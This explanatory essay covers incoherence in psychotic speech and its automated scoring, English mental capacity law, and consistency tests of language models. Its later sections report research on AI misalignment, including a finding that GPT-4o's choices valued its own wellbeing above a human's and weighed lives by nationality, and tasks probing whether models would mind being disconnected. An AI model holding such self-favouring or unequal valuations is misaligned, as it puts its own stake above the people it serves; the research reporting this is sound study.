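Clinicians use the word "incoherent" in another sense, for speech that a listener can't follow. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient talking about tension and joy. He begins sensibly enough, then says "I cannot feel joy that you, namely, look stupid", and soon afterwards "Therefore, I already have conned you". Words such as "namely" and "therefore" connect the sentences grammatically, but any connection in meaning is hard to find.

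Incoherent speech is different from incoherent belief. The man who says that his brother is dead and also that he is alive contradicts himself, but he is easy to follow. The patient who spoke about joy may have no contradictory beliefs, and it would be hard to show that he has any, because nobody can tell what he meant.

The American psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen made the clinical sense more precise in the late 1970s. On her Scale for the Assessment of Thought, Language, and Communication, an interviewer rates 18 peculiarities of speech. In derailment, a speaker slips from one subject to another that has little or no connection to it. In tangentiality, the speaker answers a question with something beside the point. Andreasen used "incoherence" for the worst case, in which the words within a sentence don't fit together and the speech is at times incomprehensible.

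She rated illogicality, drawing conclusions that don't follow, as a separate item. Of the 18 items, it is the closest to what philosophers call incoherence. She warned that illogical thinking often comes from cultural or religious values or from limited intelligence, and she told interviewers not to count it as a second symptom if it was part of a delusion.

Disorganised speech also occurs outside schizophrenia. In Andreasen's study of 113 patients, about one in six people with schizophrenia and about one in six with mania had incoherent speech. Mildly disorganised speech is common in people with no disorder, so DSM-5-TR counts it as a symptom only when it seriously impairs communication. According to the manual, clinicians may find the severity hard to judge if their linguistic background differs from the patient's.

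### How a computer scores a conversation

Transcribing interviews and rating them by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. The neuroscientist Brita Elvevåg and her colleagues pioneered one method in 2007. A program reads a large collection of texts and gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "cat" is more similar to the one for "dog" than to the one for "pencil". To score a conversation, the program averages the vectors of the words in each phrase and measures how similar in direction each phrase's vector is to the next one's.

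The measure of direction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. These are invented:

| | Phrase | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I fed the dog | (4, 1) |
| 2 | and the cat wanted some too | (3, 2) |
| 3 | and the bank put up its rates | (1, 4) |

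For phrases 1 and 2, the cosine is

(4 × 3 + 1 × 2) ÷ (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.94.

The score for phrases 2 and 3 is 0.74. The average of the two scores is 0.84, and the lower one marks the point where the speaker changed the subject. The program does not record what the speaker claimed about the dog. If phrase 2 were "I did not feed the dog", the score for phrases 1 and 2 would probably be even higher, because the two phrases would share most of their words.

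*Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to interviews with 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Five of them developed psychosis over the next two and a half years. The program used three features of each interview: the lowest similarity between two successive phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". Bedi and colleagues report that it correctly predicted whether someone would develop psychosis for 100% of the participants, compared with 79% for the best prediction from clinical ratings.

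Only five of the 34 people became ill, which is very few to base this on. The comparison with clinical ratings is also less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that nobody would become ill would have been right for 29 of the 34, or 85%.

The 100% accuracy figure is doubtful. The program treated each person as a point in three-dimensional space and drew the tightest flat-sided shape around the 29 who stayed free of psychosis. All five who became ill were outside it. The researchers say they tested prediction by leaving out one person at a time, redrawing the shape around the others, and checking whether the missing person was inside. But anyone at a corner of the shape falls outside when it is redrawn without them, and a solid shape has at least four corners. The test should therefore have misclassified at least four of the 29, for an accuracy of no more than 88% across all 34 people.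 The 100% seems to come from the shape drawn around all 29, so it describes people whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, tried again to predict psychosis from speech, using 59 at-risk people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom developed it within two years. Their program classified 83% of them correctly, while predicting that nobody would develop psychosis would have been correct for 68%. However, they had chosen 11 of the program's 14 speech features because those features differed between the people in this group who developed psychosis and those who didn't, so the program would probably be less accurate for other people.

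When the researchers applied the program to the 34 people from the earlier New York study, it identified three of the five who became ill and 24 of the 29 who didn't, an accuracy of 79%, the same as the clinical ratings. The program was also less accurate, at 72%, in telling 16 people with recent psychosis from 21 healthy people. The two studies measured coherence differently. The Los Angeles participants' answers averaged under 20 words, too short to compare phrases, so the program compared words five to eight places apart.

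### Whether the score measures coherence

The simplest objection to these methods is that they can score nonsense higher than a real sentence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared "A fox jumped over the tree" with the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a". The average similarity between neighbouring words was 0.160 in the real sentence and 0.194 in the scrambled one.

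He and colleagues then compared 131 automated measures with people's ratings of how coherent about 6,300 ordinary texts were, in English, Danish and Chinese. Only six measures tracked the ratings in all three languages, and nearly all of the correlations were below 0.3. The six included average similarity between sentences but not between neighbouring words, which gives some support to the method of Bedi and colleagues, who had compared phrases.

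Human judges did better than the usual automated measure of coherence, which is poor. A study by He and colleagues asked raters who didn't know the diagnoses to judge how coherently 94 English speakers described three pictures. People with a first episode of psychosis were rated clearly less coherent than healthy people, and those with chronic schizophrenia somewhat less. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but they did not adjust for IQ. The clinical impression that psychotic speech is harder to follow therefore seems right.

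Other recent studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025) followed 66 patients for six months after they entered hospital and found that those with more disordered thought spoke in sentences that were closer together in meaning, possibly because someone who keeps repeating the same few words scores high on similarity while saying very little. In *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) gave 41 young people at risk of psychosis 45 seconds to explain why they were the most interesting person in Singapore. The 12 who developed psychosis within a year spoke more slowly and hesitantly than those who recovered, but their word-to-word coherence was no different.

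Word count or sentence length may distinguish people with psychosis from healthy people as well as measures of coherence do. Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues tested 51 automated measures on German and Russian speakers in *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (2026). In the Russian sample, people with psychosis used an average of 93 words per task, compared with 184 for healthy people. No measure of coherence distinguished the two groups better than this word count did. In the German sample, only two measures did better than average sentence length, and both were also related to sentence length.

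People with depression used 96 words, almost as few as people with psychosis. The measures that best distinguished people with psychosis from healthy people were largely the same ones that distinguished people with depression from healthy people. Saying little may therefore be a sign of being unwell in general.

Schooling complicates the comparison because the healthy Russians had about two more years of it than the patients. After Stein and colleagues accounted for education, age, sex and speech length, and for verbal IQ in the German sample, no other measure explained more than another 10% of the variation in symptom severity. They also caution that their samples were small. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* (2024), a review, describes other research in which automated speech scores differed by education, income and race. Speech-recognition software can also add errors, because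 a misheard word looks like a sudden change of subject. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that this lowers the coherence score of someone who spoke sensibly.

The largest of the recent studies reports better accuracy. Olah, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, psychosis vulnerability and major depressive disorder*, collected speech online from 1,140 people. According to *With 5 Minutes of Recorded Speech* (2025), an account by the research charity BBRF, their program distinguished healthy people from those with schizophrenia-related or bipolar disorders with 86% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The program also used pitch and other qualities of the voice, so its accuracy is weak evidence about coherence. Several of the researchers have ties to a company that is developing such tests.

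Even 86% would be too low for screening the general population because, as with the beads task, most people flagged would be healthy.

A team from Oxford and King's College London tested 11 large language models on transcripts of psychiatric interviews. Some of the models identified people at risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy, as Bowthorpe reports in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (2026). People describe their symptoms in these interviews, so a model could do well by noting that someone reports hearing voices, even if that person speaks coherently.

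No one yet knows whether any of these programs could tell psychosis from intellectual disability. Bedi and colleagues excluded anyone with an IQ below 70, and Tan and colleagues excluded people with an intellectual disability. *Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies* describes an international project that aims to follow 2,617 people at 43 sites for two years. The project should at least show whether speech predicts psychosis in groups larger than a few dozen people.

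### Deciding whether someone can decide

Doctors and courts assess whether a person has the capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, which a diagnosis does not settle. A woman with a fever may have the capacity to decide what to eat but not whether to sell her house, and she may be able to decide about the house next week, when the fever has gone.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the test for mental capacity. Suppose Margaret, who is 81, has fallen twice at home and is now in hospital. She wants to go home, but her daughter thinks she should move to a care home. Margaret says she never falls, but she also says she keeps a telephone by the bed in case she falls.

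The assessor must start by assuming that Margaret has capacity, and give her whatever practical help she needs to make the decision. Under the Act, nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, so the assessor does not have to settle whether her daughter is right that going home is a bad idea.

The assessor next considers whether Margaret is unable to do any one of four things:

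1. Understand the information relevant to the decision, including the likely consequences of each choice. The assessor has to explain it in a way that suits her, for example in simple language.
2. Retain the information. She only has to remember it for long enough to decide.
3. Use or weigh it in making the decision.
4. Communicate the decision by any means, including sign language.

The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how the person decides rather than what she decides.

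Margaret's contradiction gives the assessor a reason to ask more questions, because it doesn't show on its own whether she can think about the risk of falling. He might ask what she would do if she fell in the night. If she says she would ring her neighbour, who has a key, she can evidently think about falling, and "I never fall" was probably pride. But if she can't keep the possibility of a fall in mind, and returns to "I never fall" each time he raises it, she may be unable to use the information.

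Even if she can't weigh the information, she lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. Dementia, a stroke, an intellectual disability and drunkenness could all qualify, and the condition can be temporary. The assessor may not infer incapacity just from her age, appearance or diagnosis. If she can't weigh the information because her son bullies her, and not because of an impairment, she does not lack capacity under the Act, although the High Court has other powers to protect her. In a dispute, the court decides on the balance of probabilities. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that the assessor should first ask whether the person is unable to decide, and only then whether an impairment is the cause.

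A confused decision meets the Act's test only if an impairment made the person unable to do better. A simple charge of irrationality requires neither the inability nor the impairment. Intellectual disability and psychosis both count as impairments, so the assessor doesn't have to settle which is responsible.

### Where consistency earns two points

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed a more structured method in the United States, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It is an interview of about 20 minutes in which the clinician explains the patient's own illness and treatment, asks questions, and scores the answers:

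| Part | Points | What the patient has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | She can explain the illness, the treatment, and its risks and benefits |
| Appreciation | 4 | She accepts that this applies to her, or has a reason for doubting it that isn't delusional |
| Reasoning | 8 | She can compare the options and think through their consequences |
| Expressing a choice | 2 | She can state a choice |

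Two of the eight points for reasoning are for logical consistency, or whether Margaret's choice follows from the reasons she gave. If she said that not being alone at night matters most to her and then chose her empty house, she would lose points. The interviewer should ask her why before deducting them, since she may have left out a reason, such as her cat.

The tool therefore tests for incoherence by the patient's own standards. But consistency is worth only two of the 20 possible points, and Grisso and Appelbaum set no pass mark. They advise clinicians not to add the four scores together, because a patient who does well on three parts but fails the fourth completely may still be unable to decide. They intended the scores to support a clinician's judgement, which must also take account of what is at stake.

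### The man who kept his foot

The best-known English case about a patient with strange beliefs predates the Act. In 1993 C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He believed that he had had an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon advised amputating his leg below the knee and put his chance of survival without the operation at 15%. C refused, saying that he would rather die with two feet than live with one.

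C agreed to more limited treatment, which removed the immediate danger, but the hospital would not rule out amputating his leg later. He asked the High Court to forbid an amputation without his written consent. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, asked whether C could take in and retain the information, whether he believed it, and whether he could weigh it to reach a choice. Although Thorpe found C's delusions obvious and his answers sometimes hard to follow, he concluded that C understood the treatment well enough and had made a clear choice, and he granted the order.

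C's refusal does not seem to have depended on his imaginary career. A surgeon with no mental illness might also prefer a high risk of death to losing a leg. C may not have fully believed the warning, though, because he was confident he would survive with the help of God and good nursing. Many religious patients with no diagnosis say the same, and hardly anyone would call them incapable for that.

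The case would have been harder if C had refused because he believed he was a great doctor and knew that gangrene was harmless. His choice would have followed from his beliefs, and his reasoning would have been as orderly as that of Locke's madman who thought he was a king, so he would have passed a capacity test that looked only for contradictions. A court could still have found that he lacked capacity, because the delusion would have kept him from believing or using the central fact.

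### Whether "use or weigh" lets in the assessor's values

Understanding and memory are fairly easy to check, because a patient can repeat the information in her own words. It is harder to tell whether she has weighed it. Critics of the test argue that an assessor who can't imagine making the patient's choice will conclude that she didn't weigh the facts properly, and so hold an unwise decision against her after all. If Margaret gives no importance to a one-in-three chance of another fall, it is unclear whether she has failed to weigh the risk or has weighed it and decided that she doesn't care.

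Anorexia makes the problem acute. In a 2012 case about a woman known as E, the judge, Peter Jackson, acknowledged that someone with severe anorexia may be in a Catch-22, since by deciding not to eat she proves that she can't decide. He found that E lacked capacity. In a 2003 study, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed ten young patients with anorexia. The patients generally did well on the MacArthur interview, but some of them said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. Their refusals followed from their values, so an assessor who thinks such a patient incapable has to object to the values themselves or to where they came from.

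One reply is that the courts have limited this. In a 2015 case about a woman who refused dialysis, Mr Justice MacDonald held that a person may consider a piece of information and give it no weight if her own values lead her to. She is unable to weigh it only if something prevents her from considering it. Another reply is that trained assessors usually agree. When the psychiatrist Ruth Cairns and her colleagues had two people separately interview 55 psychiatric inpatients, the interviewers' judgments of capacity had an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

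The doctors' agreement suggests that their judgements are not careless, but it could also come from sharing the same values. The legal limit protects Margaret, who can say why she would rather risk a fall, better than it protects the patients with anorexia. Consistency with a person's own values is a fair standard only when it is clear which values are their own. Everyone accepts that the patients with anorexia have considered the danger, but there is dispute over whether the illness has changed what they care about.

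### The objection from disability rights

The United Kingdom ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2009. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that functional tests like the English one violate this article, because states apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because they rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. The committee wants states to replace decisions made on a person's behalf with support that helps her make her own.

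The charge that the Act discriminates has some force. Suppose two men are equally bad at weighing the risks of an operation, but one has schizophrenia and the other is simply impulsive. Only the first can lose the right to refuse it. A group at the University of Essex concluded in 2014 that the Act's link to impairment is discriminatory, though it did not think the convention rules out every decision made on another person's behalf. Dropping the link is the obvious remedy, but it would let a court overrule anyone who decides badly enough. The requirement of an impairment currently protects eccentric and impulsive people from this.

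The other reply concerns people who can't decide in time even with support, such as a man who is delirious after an accident. The committee accepts that others must sometimes act for such a person, and says they should follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than what they think is good for him. Somebody still has to judge that he can't express a decision, which is in effect a judgement about his mental state.

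It is also unclear what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed in 2019 that a person's "will" means her deep and lasting commitments, and her "preferences" what she wants at the moment. If they clash seriously, others may be justified in acting on her will, whether or not she has a disability. The ground for intervening is then a kind of incoherence, and no diagnosis is needed. The proposal works well for a man with bipolar disorder who writes, while he is well, that he wants treatment if he becomes manic, then refuses it when he does. It gives much less guidance about a woman of 25 who has had anorexia since she was 13, because she has no adult commitments from before the illness to compare with what she wants now.

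## Consistency tests of AI models

Researchers have given language models such as ChatGPT many of the consistency tests that economists and psychologists devised for people. They can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, but they have little evidence about a model besides its answers. A psychiatrist who hears a patient contradict himself can also talk to his family and look up his school record.

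### Budgets and portfolios

In 2023 Chen and other researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, budget tasks about risk, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that the model's average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The Dutch householders averaged 0.881.

Andrews points out that these tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A one-line program that always spends half its money on apples and half on oranges could have done as well. Facing the fruit shopper's prices, it would buy 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 available, so the purchases don't conflict. The program would satisfy GARP at any prices and score 1.

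According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that models satisfied GARP much less well when prompted to act as specialists, such as economists or biotechnology experts. GPT-3.5's score therefore also doesn't show that models are consistent in every role.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models that answer without working through the problem first. Each model chose between investments by producing a single letter, given only their expected returns and standard deviations.

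| Axiom | What the test checks | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one investment gradually improves, it reaches a point where the model rates it equal to another | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favouring A over B and B over C goes with favouring A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
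| Reflexivity | The model treats two identical investments alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third investment leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, although the paper's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest score. The test counts only sets of three options in which a model chooses A over B and B over C, then checks whether it also chooses A over C, so choosing at random would score about 0.5.

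The low scores for reflexivity come from position bias. When both options were the same investment, several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave one letter almost every time. This does no harm in itself. A shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins is not incoherent and loses nothing. But position can also decide the choice between two investments that differ slightly. Suppose that a model's internal score for the safer investment is 1 point higher than for the riskier one, and that being listed first adds 2 points:

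| Listed first | Lead of the first option | Chance that the model picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer investment | 2 + 1 = 3 | 95% |
| Riskier investment | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |

The model usually picks whichever investment comes first, so its preference seems to reverse when the order is swapped. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by taking half the difference between the two leads, (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, which recovers the preference for the safer investment. They calculated transitivity from these corrected figures, so the high scores show that the models have a fairly stable ranking once the effect of position is removed. Someone who asks each question only once may still get inconsistent answers.

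The test with a third, clearly worse investment resembles the experiment in which a decoy memory stick influenced shoppers. The score is 2 ÷ (1 + the factor by which the odds change). Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a 15-fold change, enough to turn even odds into 15 to 1. Llama 3.1 (8B), one of the smallest models, had the best score, 0.920.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models with and without this step on four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (the axiom that people violate in the Allais paradox). The models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes.

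Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason before answering often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The models Buchanan and Foster tested did better on transitivity, perhaps because the researchers corrected for position and described each investment with just two numbers.

The reasoning models tended to choose whatever paid more on average, without being told to. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, such a model calculates that the gamble is worth $10 and takes it. Anyone who applies this rule without mistakes will satisfy all four axioms. A cautious person who takes the $5 can be just as consistent, so the models' answers may reflect a learned textbook calculation rather than a settled attitude to risk.

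Tak and colleagues also tried to make models behave emotionally, by prompting them or by altering their internal activity. Both methods lowered the consistency scores only modestly. Yet a prompt describing mild fear made models refuse every gamble. A model's choices can therefore change greatly while becoming only slightly less consistent, as with the frightened woman who stayed indoors because she overestimated the danger.

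### Tests without an answer key

A researcher can check whether a model's choices satisfy GARP, or whether its probabilities add up, using only the model's own answers. Andrews therefore proposes using such checks for training as well as testing. Researchers could invent any number of budgets or bets, measure how badly a model's answers conflict, and adjust the model to reduce the conflict.

Theorems like Afriat's imply that if a model's answers pass these checks, those answers will pass any other test of the same kind of rationality.

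Andrews measures incoherence in beliefs by the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee for each pound staked. The woman who was 70% sure of rain and 60% sure of a dry day would lose 30p on two £1 tickets, so her score is 0.15. If her figures added up to 100%, her score would be zero.

In 2025, Paleka and other researchers tested the consistency of models' beliefs by asking for forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, or two events separately and together. A model would be inconsistent if it gave a party a 30% chance of winning an election but a 40% chance of winning it and then cutting taxes, because the second outcome includes the first. Most people make the same mistake when they judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Andrews reports that Paleka's team found substantial inconsistency even in models that reason before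 answering.

They also found that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. The academics who answered questions about prostate screening showed no such link, possibly because the models differed more in general ability, which could improve both consistency and accuracy. Consistency can also be a by-product of getting better at forecasting. Andrews mentions a 2025 study by Chandak and others in which training a model on how events turned out made its forecasts more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency.

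Two conflicting answers from a model may not belong to the same believer. A model can play a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless gambler in another, so Andrews recommends testing for consistency within a single role. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Conflicts between those answers therefore don't show what the model would do if it saw both answers together.

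### Fitting choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, using both orders of the two outcomes. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

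Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome *x* gets an average value, μₓ, and a variance, σₓ², which says how much the value fluctuates. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose that the parrot has an average value of 1, the property right has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. The researchers adjusted the numbers to fit some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. If the choices often went in circles, no set of numbers would predict them well.

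The predictions were better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested this way, also ranked the outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

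Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such choices reveal stable values. In a survey of opinions, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one side, but always answered "No preference" when that option was available.

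Mazeika and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for order effects. When a model always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, they interpret this as indifference in a forced choice. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which they found improved the utility function's fit. This explanation works well for the identical investments, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked countries in one format and treated them equally in another.

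The forced choice may have produced a ranking where GPT-4o had no real preference. Or GPT-4o may have a preference but have learned to say "No preference" because that is the polite answer. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating how many lives the model would trade, so their result doesn't directly refute the ten-to-one figure.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models work harder for outcomes they prefer. A utility function fitted to some of the models' choices between outcomes predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then competed on writing and translation tasks, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what had been promised. They preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the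 time, no better than chance. The quality could have changed, because the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the prompt urged a model to try hard. A model's choices can therefore fit a utility function well even if it works no harder for the outcomes it prefers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, checked whether models' preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best. To invent an example, a town's river might range from slightly less polluted to clean enough to drink. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

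Models passed 59.5% of these comparisons on average, and individual models ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when they chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Some of their choices therefore form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 passed 41%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. Reasoning before answering raised these two scores to 59% and 74%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

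The test is strict. A single changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail a comparison, even though most models' choices moved in the right direction overall. A model could also pass without being coherent, because one that always answered "A" would choose the outcome exactly half the time in every version and never fail. The results still count against the claim that one stable ranking explains all of a model's choices, but they are a poor guide to which model is most coherent.

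The 20 repetitions also do not separate wavering from contradiction as well as the experiment on patients with brain damage did, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. Repeating a question in the same order therefore adds little information.

### One right answer and a reliable one

People also call a model consistent if it gets the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question.

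Independent mistakes would explain much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four answers right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it always failed the same 3% of families and no others, the figure would stay at 97%. The actual 86% suggests that the mistakes are mostly scattered. The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family when they had four tries. They can therefore answer such questions but sometimes slip, much as Cohen thought people do when they reason badly.

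A model that answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next is unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily have contradictory beliefs. Many of the mistakes may be errors of perception rather than reasoning, as when a logical person miscounts mugs in a blurred photograph. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text.

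### What a high score may reflect

Ability partly explains high consistency scores. The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better, and more consistent forecasters were more accurate. But GPT-3.5 outscored people on budget tasks, and even a worm's average food choices satisfy GARP. GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o both had perfect scores for transitivity. A test with two goods or two numbers may be too easy to distinguish a clever chooser from a limited one.

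A language model can also score higher because the test problems resemble its training data. That data may include textbook problems about gambles and budgets, and if developers adopt Andrews's proposal, they will also train models on the axioms themselves. A high score on similar problems would then show that the training had worked, but it would be weaker evidence of general intelligence. Researchers would need unfamiliar problems to find out whether the model was consistent beyond the kinds it was trained on.

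A fixed rule can produce perfect consistency with very little thought. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a 2026 paper on how much models will pay for features such as better cancellation terms, gives two examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to act as a student and choose the most budget-friendly option, went by price alone, which is sensible for someone with little money. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, a rule that ignores both price and features. Swapping the order of the options exposes this rule, but a test that always lists them in the same order could miss it.

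Consistency is not evidence of good aims either. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of the same Llama model, one almost indifferent to risk and the other more cautious. Suppose that one investment has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 40%. Under the values the researchers chose, the cautious version should take the first and the bolder version the second. Both versions were highly consistent, with transitivity scores of 0.958 and 1.000, but a customer could not tell from these scores which version would invest her savings as she wishes.

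Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. A model that valued ten American lives the same as one Japanese life in every comparison would pass a test of transitivity, and training it to be more consistent would not by itself make it value American and Japanese lives equally.

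## Whether incoherent AI failures show weak ability or a disorder

Passing a consistency test reveals little about a model's aims, so some researchers study how models fail. A model that keeps making the same mistake may be pursuing the wrong aim, while one whose mistakes vary may be unreliable, or the task may be too hard for it. Other researchers have given models psychiatric interviews and questionnaires, as if their failures were symptoms.

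### Whether cleverer things are more of a mess

Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he proposed that things become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and he ran a small survey to test the idea.

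Four volunteers listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The judges in this survey assessed the coherence of behaviour, not of attitudes. They had to consider how well a single fixed goal explains something's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A worm that spends its life looking for food does better on the first question than a woman with a job, two children and an allotment, though her aims may fit together perfectly.

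The survey also measured people's impressions, which may be wrong. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less coherent only because we understand fewer of its actions. The dinner guest who left the last apple looked inconsistent for the same reason.

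A reader of the post noticed another problem with the list of organisations. An organisation can become well known by being clever or single-minded, so one that is neither will probably not come to mind. The less clever organisations on the list will therefore tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations in general.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and says its results are only suggestive. He also points out that something can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If something with 10 units of ability applies 90% of them to its goal, it puts 9 to use. Something with 100 units that wastes 70% still puts 30 to use, so something very capable can also waste much of its effort.

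### Dividing error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if nearly all of its error is scatter.

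Here are two models with invented figures:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The second model has an eighth of the first model's error but higher error-incoherence. Its squared bias is 95% smaller while its variance is only 80% smaller, so variance makes up a larger share of its error.

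The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions and MMLU's general exam questions, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would mind being disconnected. Nearly all the tasks had a target, such as a correct multiple-choice answer or a set of software tests to pass, because calculating bias requires one.

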